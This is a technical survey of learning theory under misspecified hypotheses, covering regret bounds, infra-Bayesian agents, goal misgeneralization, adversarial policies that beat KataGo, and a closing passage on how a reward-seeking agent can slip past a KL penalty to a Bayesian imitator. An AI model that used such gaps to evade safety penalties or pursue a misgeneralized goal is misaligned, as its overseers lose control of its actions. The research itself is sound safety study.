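A wrong hypothesis class isn't always harmful. Suppose an agent assumes that coin flips are independent and that every bias of the coin is equally likely. After h heads in n flips, its forecast for heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips alternate, the forecast approaches 1/2. This forecast misses the pattern, but no hypothesis in the class does better.

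*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* also gives a sequence on which the rule never converges: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast for heads | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 67% | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 35% | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 67% | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 34% | 64 heads |

At the end of every block, the agent gives a probability of about two-thirds to the outcome that is about to disappear. It then favours the wrong side for the first third of the next block, and each block is longer than the last. Over the first 20 blocks, or about a million flips, an agent that bet on the likelier side would be wrong about 350,000 times, while one that expected each flip to match the previous one would be wrong about 20 times.

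The Bayesian bound still holds here. Over those million flips, the agent's total log loss is at most about 20 bits more than that of the best single bias, but no single bias predicts this sequence well.

### Low regret inside the class, failure outside it

When an agent chooses actions, its policy can have low regret on every hypothesis and still make an obvious mistake forever. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example. A good action always has a loss of 0 and a bad action always has a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes. The agent's hypotheses are all bandits, so under each one, an observation depends only on the latest action and chance. The policy plays the bad action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the good action when the pattern breaks.

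In a bandit where each observation is a fair coin flip, the policy takes two bad actions on average before it sees the pattern break, and the average is at most 2.2 in any bandit. With an effective lifetime of 1,000 steps, the policy's normalized regret is therefore at most about 0.002. But if the real environment alternates between 0 and 1, the policy plays the bad action on every step. A little noise in the environment wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of failure, because a similar policy could tolerate occasional breaks in the pattern and still have low regret on every bandit.

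A larger class can remove this failure. The class of environments with a finite number of hidden states includes one that alternates, so a policy that learns every environment in the class can't fail on that one. But the policy could still fail on a sequence that is 1 at every square-free position and 0 elsewhere. (A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 6 and 10 are square-free and 12 is not.) A short program can generate this sequence, but every environment in the larger class makes a long stretch of it extremely unlikely.

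The post concedes that the example feels contrived, since it isn't clear why training would produce such a policy. Low regret on the hypotheses doesn't rule the policy out, so any explanation of why training wouldn't produce it would have to come from the training method. Whether trained systems fail in similar ways is a separate, empirical question.

Suppose an agent knows that its actions never affect its observations, and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence nonzero probability. Even when the truth is outside its hypotheses, an exactly Bayes-optimal agent of this kind never picks an action that is worse than another for every possible observation, because switching to the better action would reduce its expected loss and change nothing else. This guarantee can fail once the agent gives any weight to hypotheses in which its actions affect what happens later.

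### An agent led on by false promises

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how that can happen. An agent experiments and finds no connection between its actions and its observations. The observations then spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of good observations if the agent keeps taking an action that lowers its reward until a certain step. The agent complies, but the good observations don't come, and a new message apologizes and promises a reward at a later step.

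An agent can fall for this repeatedly if its prior gives a fair amount of weight to true promises for each possible date and treats such messages as almost impossible unless the promise is true. The agent then takes each new message as strong evidence that the latest promise is true. None of these hypotheses contains a trap, because every promised reward arrives after a fixed number of steps. The class is learnable, and the agent's regret goes to zero on every hypothesis in it, but the class does not include the environment with the false promises.

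To see how much this could cost, suppose that at step t a message asks for a costly action until step 2t and promises good observations from then until step 4t. The action costs 0.1 per step, the good observations would save 0.5 per step, and the agent gives each new promise even odds. Complying looks worthwhile if

0.1 < 0.5 · 0.5 · x(1 + x), where x = γ^t.

This holds until x falls to about 0.31, which takes roughly 1.2 effective lifetimes. The agent therefore loses at least 69% of what it would lose by complying forever. Making γ closer to 1 doesn't help, because the period of compliance grows with the lifetime.

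### Can a simplicity prior find partial patterns?

The false promises depend on a strange prior. A prior based on simplicity would presumably not favour "comply and you will be rewarded" much more than "refuse and you will be rewarded". The closest known results are about Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs more weight. It learns to predict any sequence that comes from a computable source, but this guarantee does not cover sequences that are only partly regular.

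*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies sequences in which, for example, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, perhaps not even computable. It proves that a normalized version of Solomonoff induction gives the correct even bits a probability approaching 1. The theorem covers any computable rule that makes infinitely many predictions along the sequence, all of them correct. An image classifier faces a similar problem, because a simple rule may connect images to labels even if no simple rule generates the images.

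Because the rule is computable, the proof can stop any program that breaks it at the first bit where it does so, which makes the program a complete description of a finite string. A theorem about program lengths implies that such descriptions eventually have negligible weight compared with all the programs that print the sequence so far.

The theorem depends on normalization. Some programs halt or get stuck, so unnormalized Solomonoff induction gives some probability to the sequence ending. On certain sequences this probability keeps returning to high values, and the forecasts for the even bits don't converge to 1. Lattimore and colleagues found this surprising, since earlier results hadn't depended on normalization. They gave no rate of convergence and left open whether the theorem extends to random patterns, such as one in which each even bit has a two-thirds chance of being 1.

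In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves the random case for a predictor with access to a reflective oracle. The oracle lets the predictor's class include hypotheses that refer to the predictor's own forecasts. One such hypothesis follows the partial rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. Because this hypothesis is in the class, the predictor's log loss can exceed the hypothesis's log loss by at most a constant that depends on the length of the hypothesis's description. The two make identical forecasts where the rule doesn't apply, so the whole difference in loss comes from the steps where it does.

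The rule can also be looser, giving only a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a 1 at each step. If d_t is the distance from the forecast to the permitted interval at step t, then in any environment that obeys the limits

expected total of d_t² ≤ (K + C) · ln 2 / 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the two limits and C is a constant. If K + C is 100 bits, the forecast misses the interval by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 steps on average, however long the sequence.

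So a Bayesian mixture with enough hypotheses can learn part of a world that it can't fully describe. But these results are about prediction, and no computer can run the predictors exactly. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* leaves open whether an agent that chose its actions with a Solomonoff prior would learn to ignore the false promises, because the possibility of large future rewards might make a big difference.

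### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis express partial knowledge. Each hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. For a single coin flip, a credal set is an interval, such as a probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.45. For a sequence of bits, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to zeros at the even positions. The odd bits can follow any distribution, including an uncomputable one.

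The agent does not average over the distributions inside a credal set. An average would be a single distribution, with definite predictions about the odd bits as well. Instead, the agent judges each action by its worst case:

choose the action a that maximizes min E_μ[reward of a], with the minimum over every distribution μ in the credal set.

The agent also has an ordinary prior over its credal sets. It finds the worst case within each set and averages these worst cases using the prior. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses the name Murphy for the imaginary opponent that picks the worst case.

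*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. A bet pays $100 if it correctly predicts the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People usually value bets on red and black equally, but pay less for either bet on the unknown urn. No prior explains this if people value money linearly, because a Bayesian's values for red and black must add up to $100 for each urn. With a credal set in which the chance of red is between 40% and 60%, either bet on the unknown urn is worth only $40 under the rule.

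Kosoy explained on AXRP that an agent can abandon a plan it previously considered best if it updates a credal set by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. The plan may have accepted a small loss in one outcome to avoid a large loss in another, but after observing the first outcome the agent no longer counts the second. Kosoy and Appel therefore replace credal sets with more general objects that also record how well the agent would have done in the outcomes that didn't happen.

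### A bet against a good predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example of how the worst-case rule can prevent losses. A predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega chooses one to ask a player, who can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet. The player wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Omega is good at predicting both the correct answers and the player's answers.

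Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that the correct answer doesn't depend on how he bets. He expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 per round, so he accepts. But his planned answers are both right only a quarter of the time. In all other cases Omega asks a question that he will get wrong, so his true expected payoff is

0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 per round.

Over 100 rounds, Bob expects to gain $5 and on average loses $47.50.

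Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that allows every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever answers she plans, the set includes a distribution in which Omega picks a question she will get wrong whenever such a question exists. Her worst case is therefore −$0.475 if she bets and $0 if she refuses, so she refuses.

Bob could also avoid the losses by giving some weight to the hypothesis that Omega's choice of question depends on his answers. The example therefore shows the danger of leaving out a hypothesis, and Ingrid is safe because hers makes no assumption about Omega's behaviour. The result also depends on how well Omega can predict answers. If Ingrid could answer by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and betting would gain her $0.05 per round on average.

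### Infra-Bayesian regret

For an agent that acts over time, a hypothesis is a law, which specifies a set of permitted environments Λ. With L(π, e) again standing for the loss of policy π in environment e, the regret of π on the law is

Regret(π, Λ) = max L(π, e) − min max L(π′, e),

where both maxima are over the environments in Λ and the minimum is over all policies π′. If Λ contains only one environment, this is ordinary regret.

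Regret here compares the agent's loss with the lowest loss that any policy could guarantee, which is easier to match than the loss of the best policy for the actual environment. Several laws can be true at once, and the strictest comparison comes from the one that allows the lowest guaranteed loss. If one true law allows a policy to guarantee a loss of 0.5 per step and a more detailed one allows 0.2, an agent with low regret on both will eventually lose no more than about 0.2 per step. This doesn't mean the agent will find a policy that would lose only 0.05 in the actual environment.

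This definition can rule out the square-free failure. Suppose the agent loses 0.5 whenever it plays the bad action and another 0.5 whenever it observes a 1, and its class includes the law "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and the rest can be anything". Under this law, at most two-thirds of the observations can be 1s, so always playing the good action guarantees a loss of at most 0.333 per step. The square-free sequence obeys the law, and about 61% of its bits are 1s. If the agent played the bad action whenever it saw this sequence, Murphy could produce the sequence and make it lose 0.304 + 0.5 = 0.804 per step. Its regret on the law would be about 0.47, so an agent with low regret on this law can't fail this way.

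The law describes the sequence closely enough, though not exactly. If the bad action added only 0.02 to the loss, the square-free sequence would bring the agent's loss to 0.324 per step. Murphy could cause a larger loss by showing as many 1s as the law allows, so an agent with low regret could still fail in this way. In general, the laws have to explain the agent's good outcomes closely enough that the unexplained part is worth less than the loss from the mistake. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* also shows that the earlier failure on the alternating sequence can still occur when every law is the infra-Bayesian version of a bandit. An infra-Bayesian agent with a strange enough prior can be misled by the false promises too.

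### What Kosoy and Appel have proved

Any class of infra-Bayesian bandits is learnable. The proof uses the same method as for ordinary bandits, which is to mostly play the action with the lowest average loss so far. Over time, Murphy can't push the best action's average loss above its worst-case value. Kosoy also proved that classes of laws with finitely many hidden states are learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does, a condition that excludes traps.

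Kosoy gives a rate for bandits with possibly infinitely many actions. In one example, an algorithm sets the timing of a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but they split them between the beach and the cinema in ways nobody can predict, perhaps partly in response to the lights. The algorithm has to learn the fixed averages even though it can't predict the split. Ordinary bandit theory doesn't apply, because an action's average reward can change from day to day. Theories of adversarial bandits don't apply either, because they require a limited number of actions or a regular connection between actions and rewards. Drivers might break that regularity by suddenly changing their behaviour when a light's timing crosses some threshold.

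In this example, an algorithm based on UCB has regret that grows like √N over N days, up to logarithmic factors. This regret is relative to the best fixed timing under the worst permitted behaviour by drivers. In some problems where the best action is clearly better than the rest, regret grows only logarithmically.

The bound requires each credal set to have a particular linear form, meaning that it consists of the distributions whose average outcome satisfies certain equations. Inequalities such as "this action earns at least 0.7 on average" don't qualify, although they may seem the most natural kind of partial knowledge. Kosoy reports strong negative results for some simple problems outside the linear form.

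Appel and Kosoy later tightened the bound. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two versions are

- Kosoy (2024): Z² · (1/s + 1) · R · √(WT)
- Appel and Kosoy (2025): Z · (1/s + 1) · R · √(WT)

over T steps. Z is the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, and W is roughly the number of equations that define each credal set. The number s measures the angle at which a credal set meets the boundary of the space of all distributions, and a small angle makes the bound worse. R measures how sensitive the problem is to small errors. Neither bound depends on the number of actions or possible observations.

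With Z = 10, W = 4, s = 0.1 and R = 1, the older formula gives a regret bound of 2.2 million after a million steps, which is vacuous because rewards are at most 1 per step. The newer formula gives 220,000, or 0.22 per step.

Appel and Kosoy's method works for many other classes. At each step, an estimator forecasts the outcome of every action. The algorithm then picks its action to keep regret low under every hypothesis that roughly agrees with the forecasts. If the action would have high regret under some hypothesis, it should produce evidence for or against that hypothesis.

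The estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis places bets against the market's forecasts, and the estimator chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant. A true hypothesis would reliably make money if the forecasts kept falling outside its credal set. But no bettor can ever own more than the total wealth, so the errors have to stop adding up. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error relative to a true hypothesis is at most

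ln(2 · number of hypotheses / δ).

For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this limit is about 12, no matter how many steps the agent takes. It closely resembles the log(1/w) bound for Bayesian prediction. But when hypotheses are credal sets, forecasts can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic about rewards, so the market includes an extra bettor that profits from that optimism.

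Appel and Kosoy also cover reinforcement learning in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. Over T episodes, regret is at most of the order of

H · √(S³ · A · T).

The best earlier bound grew like T^⅔, so the new one is better when T is large enough. If rewards are on the same scale and we ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷ · A, which is 50 million episodes for 10 states and 5 actions.

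The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret that grows like √T in this setting. They mention an efficient algorithm for a similar game, but it has to observe its opponent's actions, which makes little sense when the opponent stands for everything the agent can't predict.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also considers a more conventional regret bound, with one term that is sublinear in the number of steps T and another proportional to T times the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. If that distance is 0.01, the agent may keep losing roughly 0.01 per step forever. Appel and Kosoy object that such results typically need a model that is roughly right in every state, whereas realistic models are often accurate only in particular regions. A credal set can make precise predictions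 where the agent knows a lot and allow a wide range of possibilities elsewhere.

### How strong is the guarantee?

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that infra-Bayesianism's general guarantees are "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. In its main example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. It expects the worst from everything its laws leave open, so rain and a stubbed toe don't surprise it. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. If these pleasant surprises are worth more than avoiding a burn, they can't be a trick to get it to touch the stove, so none of its laws explains them. A low-regret agent could then do anything, including touch the stove.

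One proposed remedy is a law under which the stove burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most x per step. It is hard to choose the period for the average. If the period is a fixed number of steps, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate the law, much as the doubling blocks make Laplace's rule fail. If the period is the agent's whole life, the law depends on γ, and the class may no longer be learnable. For example, under one possible law, the stove can burn the agent only as many times as half the steps in its lifetime, and will turn things to gold after that. The agent could test this law only by spending half its life touching the stove.

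A commenter, apparently Kosoy, replied that an agent in this position would touch the stove only to explore, and that people who experimented with chemicals once looked foolish too. A natural algorithm with low infra-Bayesian regret would resemble UCB, which tries an action only if some plausible hypothesis recommends it. The post's author answered that the agent had already explored the stove, and that a change in the weather shouldn't undo what it had learned.

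The reply concedes that low infra-Bayesian regret doesn't imply leaving the stove alone. The same commenter proposed a stricter standard that would imply it, but withdrew it after noticing that two laws can both be true without any policy being optimal for both. The commenter tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove sometimes, because it can never rule out every way that touching it might help. If that is right, anyone relying on such an agent needs to know how often it would touch the stove, and the regret bounds limit this only by limiting the total loss.

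### Can gradient training produce such agents?

The theorems are about specially designed algorithms. Ordinary training on many tasks minimizes average loss, which is why Mikulik and colleagues' networks ended up close to Bayesian agents. To produce an agent that plans for the worst case, trainers would have to change the training objective or the situations included in training.

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2022) manipulated how a network's training experience was generated, which made the resulting agents sensitive to risk and ambiguity in simple decision problems. An agent that is averse to ambiguity treats an unknown probability differently from a known one, as people do with Ellsberg's urns. This shows that gradient training can produce behaviour that no ordinary Bayes-optimal agent would have. But cautious behaviour does not by itself satisfy an infra-Bayesian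 regret bound, which would require low regret on every law in some class.

Another approach is to train for minimax regret. One part of the training system searches for environments where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. This differs from minimizing worst-case loss. Suppose a safe action has a loss of 0.5 in each of two environments, and a risky one has a loss of 0.6 in the first and 0 in the second. The safe action has the lower worst-case loss, but its regret reaches 0.5 in the second environment, while the risky action's regret is at most 0.1. An infra-Bayesian learner combines the two standards, because it needs low regret on every law and uses the worst-case loss within each.

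Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied agents that learn to pursue the wrong goal because it usually leads to the same behaviour as the right one. Suppose the two goals conflict in one training environment in a thousand, and pursuing the wrong goal there reduces the reward by 1. The average reward then falls by 0.001, so training that comes within 0.001 of the best average could still produce the wrong goal. The worst-case regret is 1, so training that came close to minimizing worst-case regret could not produce that goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result.

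In their experiments with small grid worlds, agents trained on randomly chosen environments learned the wrong goal when conflicts were rare. Methods that searched for high-regret environments were more robust but did not always find a minimax-regret policy. They also had to estimate regret, since the best possible score in an environment is usually unknown. The search can find only environments that the trainers' generator can produce, so minimax-regret training protects against rare situations but not ones the generator leaves out.

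## Which misspecification results constrain deployed agents?

Deployed agents meet situations that their developers left out of training, so theorems about wrong hypotheses seem directly relevant to them. How much a theorem matters in practice depends on what it assumes about the agent. Lower bounds on regret hold for every learning algorithm, including SGD. Upper bounds cover particular algorithms, some of which can use a neural network as a component. Counterexamples like the agent that believed false promises show only that an agent with low regret on its hypotheses may fail elsewhere. Applying theorems about exact Bayesian updating to a neural network requires separate evidence.

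### Small prediction errors can make a search hopeless

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent can start with good features and still need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Features are numbers that describe each situation and action, and in practice they might come from the last layer of a neural network. "Good" here means that some weighted sum of the features predicts future reward to within a small error for every situation and action.

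In one example, an agent moves through a tree, going left or right at each step, and after 20 steps it reaches one of about a million leaves. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Without information about which leaf has the reward, the agent has to try about half the leaves on average, even if it has a complete map of the tree.

The features don't help the agent find the winning leaf. About 11,000 features are enough to give every leaf its own direction, with all the directions nearly at right angles. If the weights in the sum equal the features of the winning leaf, the prediction is 1 for that leaf and within 0.1 of zero for every other. So an accurate predictor exists, but the agent can't find its weights without finding the leaf. If the predictions had to be exact, about 11,000 well-chosen measurements would determine the weights. With an error of 0.1 allowed, they don't,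 because a reward of 0 at one leaf is consistent with almost any other leaf being the winner.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, worked out how the cost depends on the accuracy the agent needs. In their simplest setting, the agent can look up the exact reward of any action and wants one within δ of the best. They proved two results:

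- For some sets of features, with enough actions, the agent needs at least ½ · exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²) queries.
- For every set of features, about 4d · log log d + 16 queries are enough if δ is above 2ε(1 + √(2d)), however many actions there are.

With 1,000 features, getting within 2ε of the best action can take about 18 trillion queries, while getting within about 91ε takes fewer than 8,000. Features can therefore be good enough for one accuracy target and useless for a stricter one. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) draws the same contrast.

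The second result is reassuring only when d, the number of features, is small. If the last layer of a network has 4,096 features that predict rewards to within 0.01, the guarantee allows a loss of 1.83, which is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1. With 10 features, the allowed loss is 0.11.

Lattimore and colleagues note that in ordinary prediction, where a learner is judged on fresh examples from a fixed distribution, the average squared error after n examples is about d/n + ε². The number of features, d, doesn't multiply the misspecification error, ε. An agent, however, picks the action with the highest predicted reward, which may be an action whose reward it overestimates. A low average error on test data therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent's choices are nearly optimal.

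### Competing with the best policy in a class

Another way to handle misspecification is to assume nothing about the environment and compare the agent only with the best policy in some class Π. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, asked which classes make this feasible. They measure a class by its spanning capacity C(Π), the largest number of combinations of state and action that policies in Π can collectively reach at a single step in any deterministic environment.

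If the agent has a simulator that it can reset to any state, it needs at least about C(Π)/ε² samples to get within ε of the best policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs at most H times that many for tasks of H steps. A policy class can be huge and still have a small capacity C(Π). For instance, if each policy presses a button in just one state and does nothing in all others, the class may contain millions of policies, but its capacity is only H + 1.

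A large neural network that can memorize 50,000 random labels can presumably also memorize a route of 50 left or right turns. If so, the class of policies it can represent contains one for every such route, and the capacity of that class is at least 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. No algorithm, including SGD, can then guarantee finding nearly the best policy in every environment with a realistic amount of experience.

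Without resets, learning may take too many attempts even when the capacity is modest. Jia and colleagues construct environments with an enormous number of combination locks. Each attempt starts at a random lock, and for a small share of the locks, following the best policy raises the chance of a reward at the end from one half to three quarters. The agent can't tell from the states whether an earlier action was right, and it almost never sees the same lock twice. In one version, the capacity grows like 2^√H, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, but the number of attempts needed to learn grows exponentially in H. An agent that could reset to a lock it had already seen would learn much faster.

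They also identify a structure that makes learning without resets feasible, in which a small set of core policies covers everything the other policies do, except on routes through a few special states. The agent can then use data from the core policies to evaluate many other policies at once. Nobody has shown that the policies of a deep network have this structure.

### Do the hard cases resemble real tasks?

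Du and colleagues argue that their lower bounds are not pathological, because almost any randomly chosen features make the tree hard. But they chose the tree by hand, and their argument doesn't show that environments like it, with one hidden reward, are common.

Some real tasks resemble the tree, such as guessing a password or searching for a long sequence of steps when the only feedback comes at the end. Most tasks give more clues. Go, for example, has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, yet a program became superhuman at it by playing itself. It could not have done so if the positions were as unrelated as the leaves of the tree.

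Agents also rarely start from nothing. Du and colleagues point out that if the best policy is linear in the features, an agent that can watch an expert needs only polynomially many examples, while reinforcement learning alone may need exponentially many. A language model learns from human text before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already succeed at a task occasionally. The lower bounds are therefore much less relevant to tasks people have demonstrated, though they may still matter for tasks nobody has done.

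The lower bounds mainly mean that a developer cannot conclude that training will find a good agent just because predictions are accurate everywhere or the class contains a good policy.

### Regret that grows with the error

With only a few actions to choose from, an agent can afford to try them all, and errors do less harm. Foster and Rakhlin proved this for SquareCB, the algorithm that turns a predictor's estimates into action probabilities. Suppose some function in the predictor's class is within ε of the true expected loss for every action in every situation. With K actions, and with R again limiting the predictor's squared-error regret, the agent's expected regret over T steps is at most

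2√(KTR) + 5ε√K · T.

The bound compares the agent with any policy, including policies outside the class. The first term is the regret from learning, and the second is the regret from misspecification. The second term grows linearly because more data can't improve a predictor beyond the best function in its class.

These are the two terms for K = 10, ε = 0.01 and R = 100, without their constants:

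| Steps T | Learning: √(KTR) | Misspecification: ε√K · T |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 3,160 |
| 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 316,000 |

In a trial of 100,000 steps, a developer would see mostly regret from learning. After ten million steps, most of the bound comes from a one-percentage-point error that was present from the start. With constants included, the bound at a million steps is about 0.22 per step.

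The agent also has to explore forever. If the class is correct, SquareCB's parameter γ can grow with T, so the agent takes worse-looking actions less and less often. With ε = 0.01 and ten actions, the γ set by the theorem levels off at about 447. The agent then takes an action that looks 0.1 worse than the best with a probability of about 1.8%, however long it runs.

The developer must know ε to set γ this way. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, removed this requirement by running several copies of the algorithm with different guesses of ε and shifting towards those that do well. Their bound also uses the root-mean-square error over the situations that occur instead of the largest error. If a predictor is exact in 99% of situations and off by 0.1 in the rest, the largest error is 0.1, but the root-mean-square error is 0.01.

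The extra regret from misspecification still grows linearly with T. Foster and colleagues cite a lower bound for linear predictors with d features, which implies that no algorithm can avoid a term of order ε√d · T in the worst case. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) compares the extra regret of several algorithms, which is proportional to T in each case. Work on agents that choose several items at once, such as *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026), still measures misspecification by the largest error ε.

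Nobody has proved that a neural network's R is small, and even if it is, the developer wouldn't know how large the linear term is. Foster and colleagues note that estimating ε appears to require knowing the true expected losses. Test data show how well the network predicts the outcomes of actions that someone took, but ε depends on every available action.

The linear growth is easy to find in trained networks. When Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on few tasks, the models behaved much like a predictor whose added error on new tasks never goes away.

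### A wrong prior on a short task

A Bayesian agent can eventually recover from a bad prior if the prior gives the truth some weight and there are no traps. Many tasks are too short for that. For example, a news site may get only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bounded what a wrong prior costs an agent that uses Thompson sampling. Let ε now be the total variation distance between the agent's prior and the true distribution of tasks, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's expected total reward over H steps is within

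2H²ε

of what it would be with the right prior.

The proof shows that, on average, the two posteriors differ by at most 2ε at each step. Thompson sampling acts on one draw from the posterior, so the wrong prior changes its action with probability at most 2ε per step. Over H steps, the two agents' histories diverge with probability at most 2Hε. If they diverge, total reward differs by at most H, so the expected loss is at most 2H²ε. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about H²ε/2, so the bound can't be tightened by more than a factor of about four in general.

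With ε = 0.01, an agent loses at most 2 of a possible 10 units of reward on a 10-step task. At 50 steps, the bound reaches 50, which is all the reward available, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore useful only for short tasks and nearly correct priors.

Simchowitz and colleagues' bound applies to a trained network only if the network behaves like Thompson sampling, as Lee and colleagues' transformers should when training works well. A simpler bound holds for any fixed agent, however it was trained. If the distribution of tasks in deployment differs from the training distribution by ε in total variation, the agent's expected total reward over H steps changes by at most εH. For 10 steps and ε = 0.01, that is 0.1. This bound limits the change in the agent's own performance, whereas Simchowitz and colleagues' bound compares the agent with one that has the right prior.

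However, the total variation distance between a finite list of training tasks and a continuous distribution of new tasks is 1, the maximum, even if every new task closely resembles one on the list. Neither bound guarantees anything at that distance, yet Raventós and colleagues found that a network can generalize well from such a list.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The policies in the previous section fail on histories to which all their hypotheses assign extremely low probability. It was unclear whether training would ever produce such policies, and the best evidence that it can comes from Go.

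KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go mostly by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring, a threat that KataGo doesn't respond to in time. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

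Even amateurs beat the adversary at Go. Yet its strategy works against other superhuman programs, and human experts can carry it out without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions of this kind, and the resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved program. They also tested a version of KataGo that had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence. These are some of the results, where search means the number of positions KataGo examines before each move:

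| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, practised on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, practised on ring positions | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, practised on more positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
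| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

KataGo is already superhuman when it searches about 64 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a professional-level program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent is a copy of itself may never explore the positions that would reveal its mistake.

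These results resemble the theoretical failures in that KataGo does extremely well on the games its training makes likely and fails reliably on a pattern that training made rare. A test on ordinary games would hardly reveal the problem. If the pattern came up by chance in one game in 10,000 and KataGo always lost those games, its win rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points.

But the analogy is loose. Nobody has proved a regret bound for KataGo over any class of opponents. The adversary attacked a frozen copy that couldn't learn from its losses, whereas the agents in the theory keep learning. When KataGo's developer trained it on the attack, it stopped losing to that adversary. Its losses also weren't caused by misspecification in the strict sense, because KataGo is given the rules and the whole board, and a perfect player would need no hypothesis about its opponent. It lost because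 its training hadn't produced perfect play in positions that rarely came up.

The experiments show that training can produce such policies, despite the objection that they are too contrived, and that blocking one attack may leave very similar ones open. They don't confirm any theorem about misspecified learners.

### Tying an agent to a Bayesian imitator

To limit how much reinforcement learning changes a language model, developers often penalize the model for moving away from a base policy, usually the model as it was after learning to predict human text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent from the base policy, which is large if the agent often does something the base policy would almost never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that all leading language models of the time were trained this way.

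"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proves that penalizing an agent's KL divergence from a base policy can fail to keep the agent safe, even if the base policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trusted humans. Training makes the imitator give a reasonable probability to whatever the humans do, but safety requires it to give almost no probability to what they would never do. Suppose the humans never press a certain button, but the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 0.001 because it can't be sure they never will. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, although its divergence from the humans is infinite.

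The theorem shows how a reward-seeking agent can exploit this. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which assigns higher prior probability to shorter programs. Let E be an event that has never happened before.

1. Take any hypothesis about how the humans behave. There is a modified version that makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
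2. The modified program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour the original.
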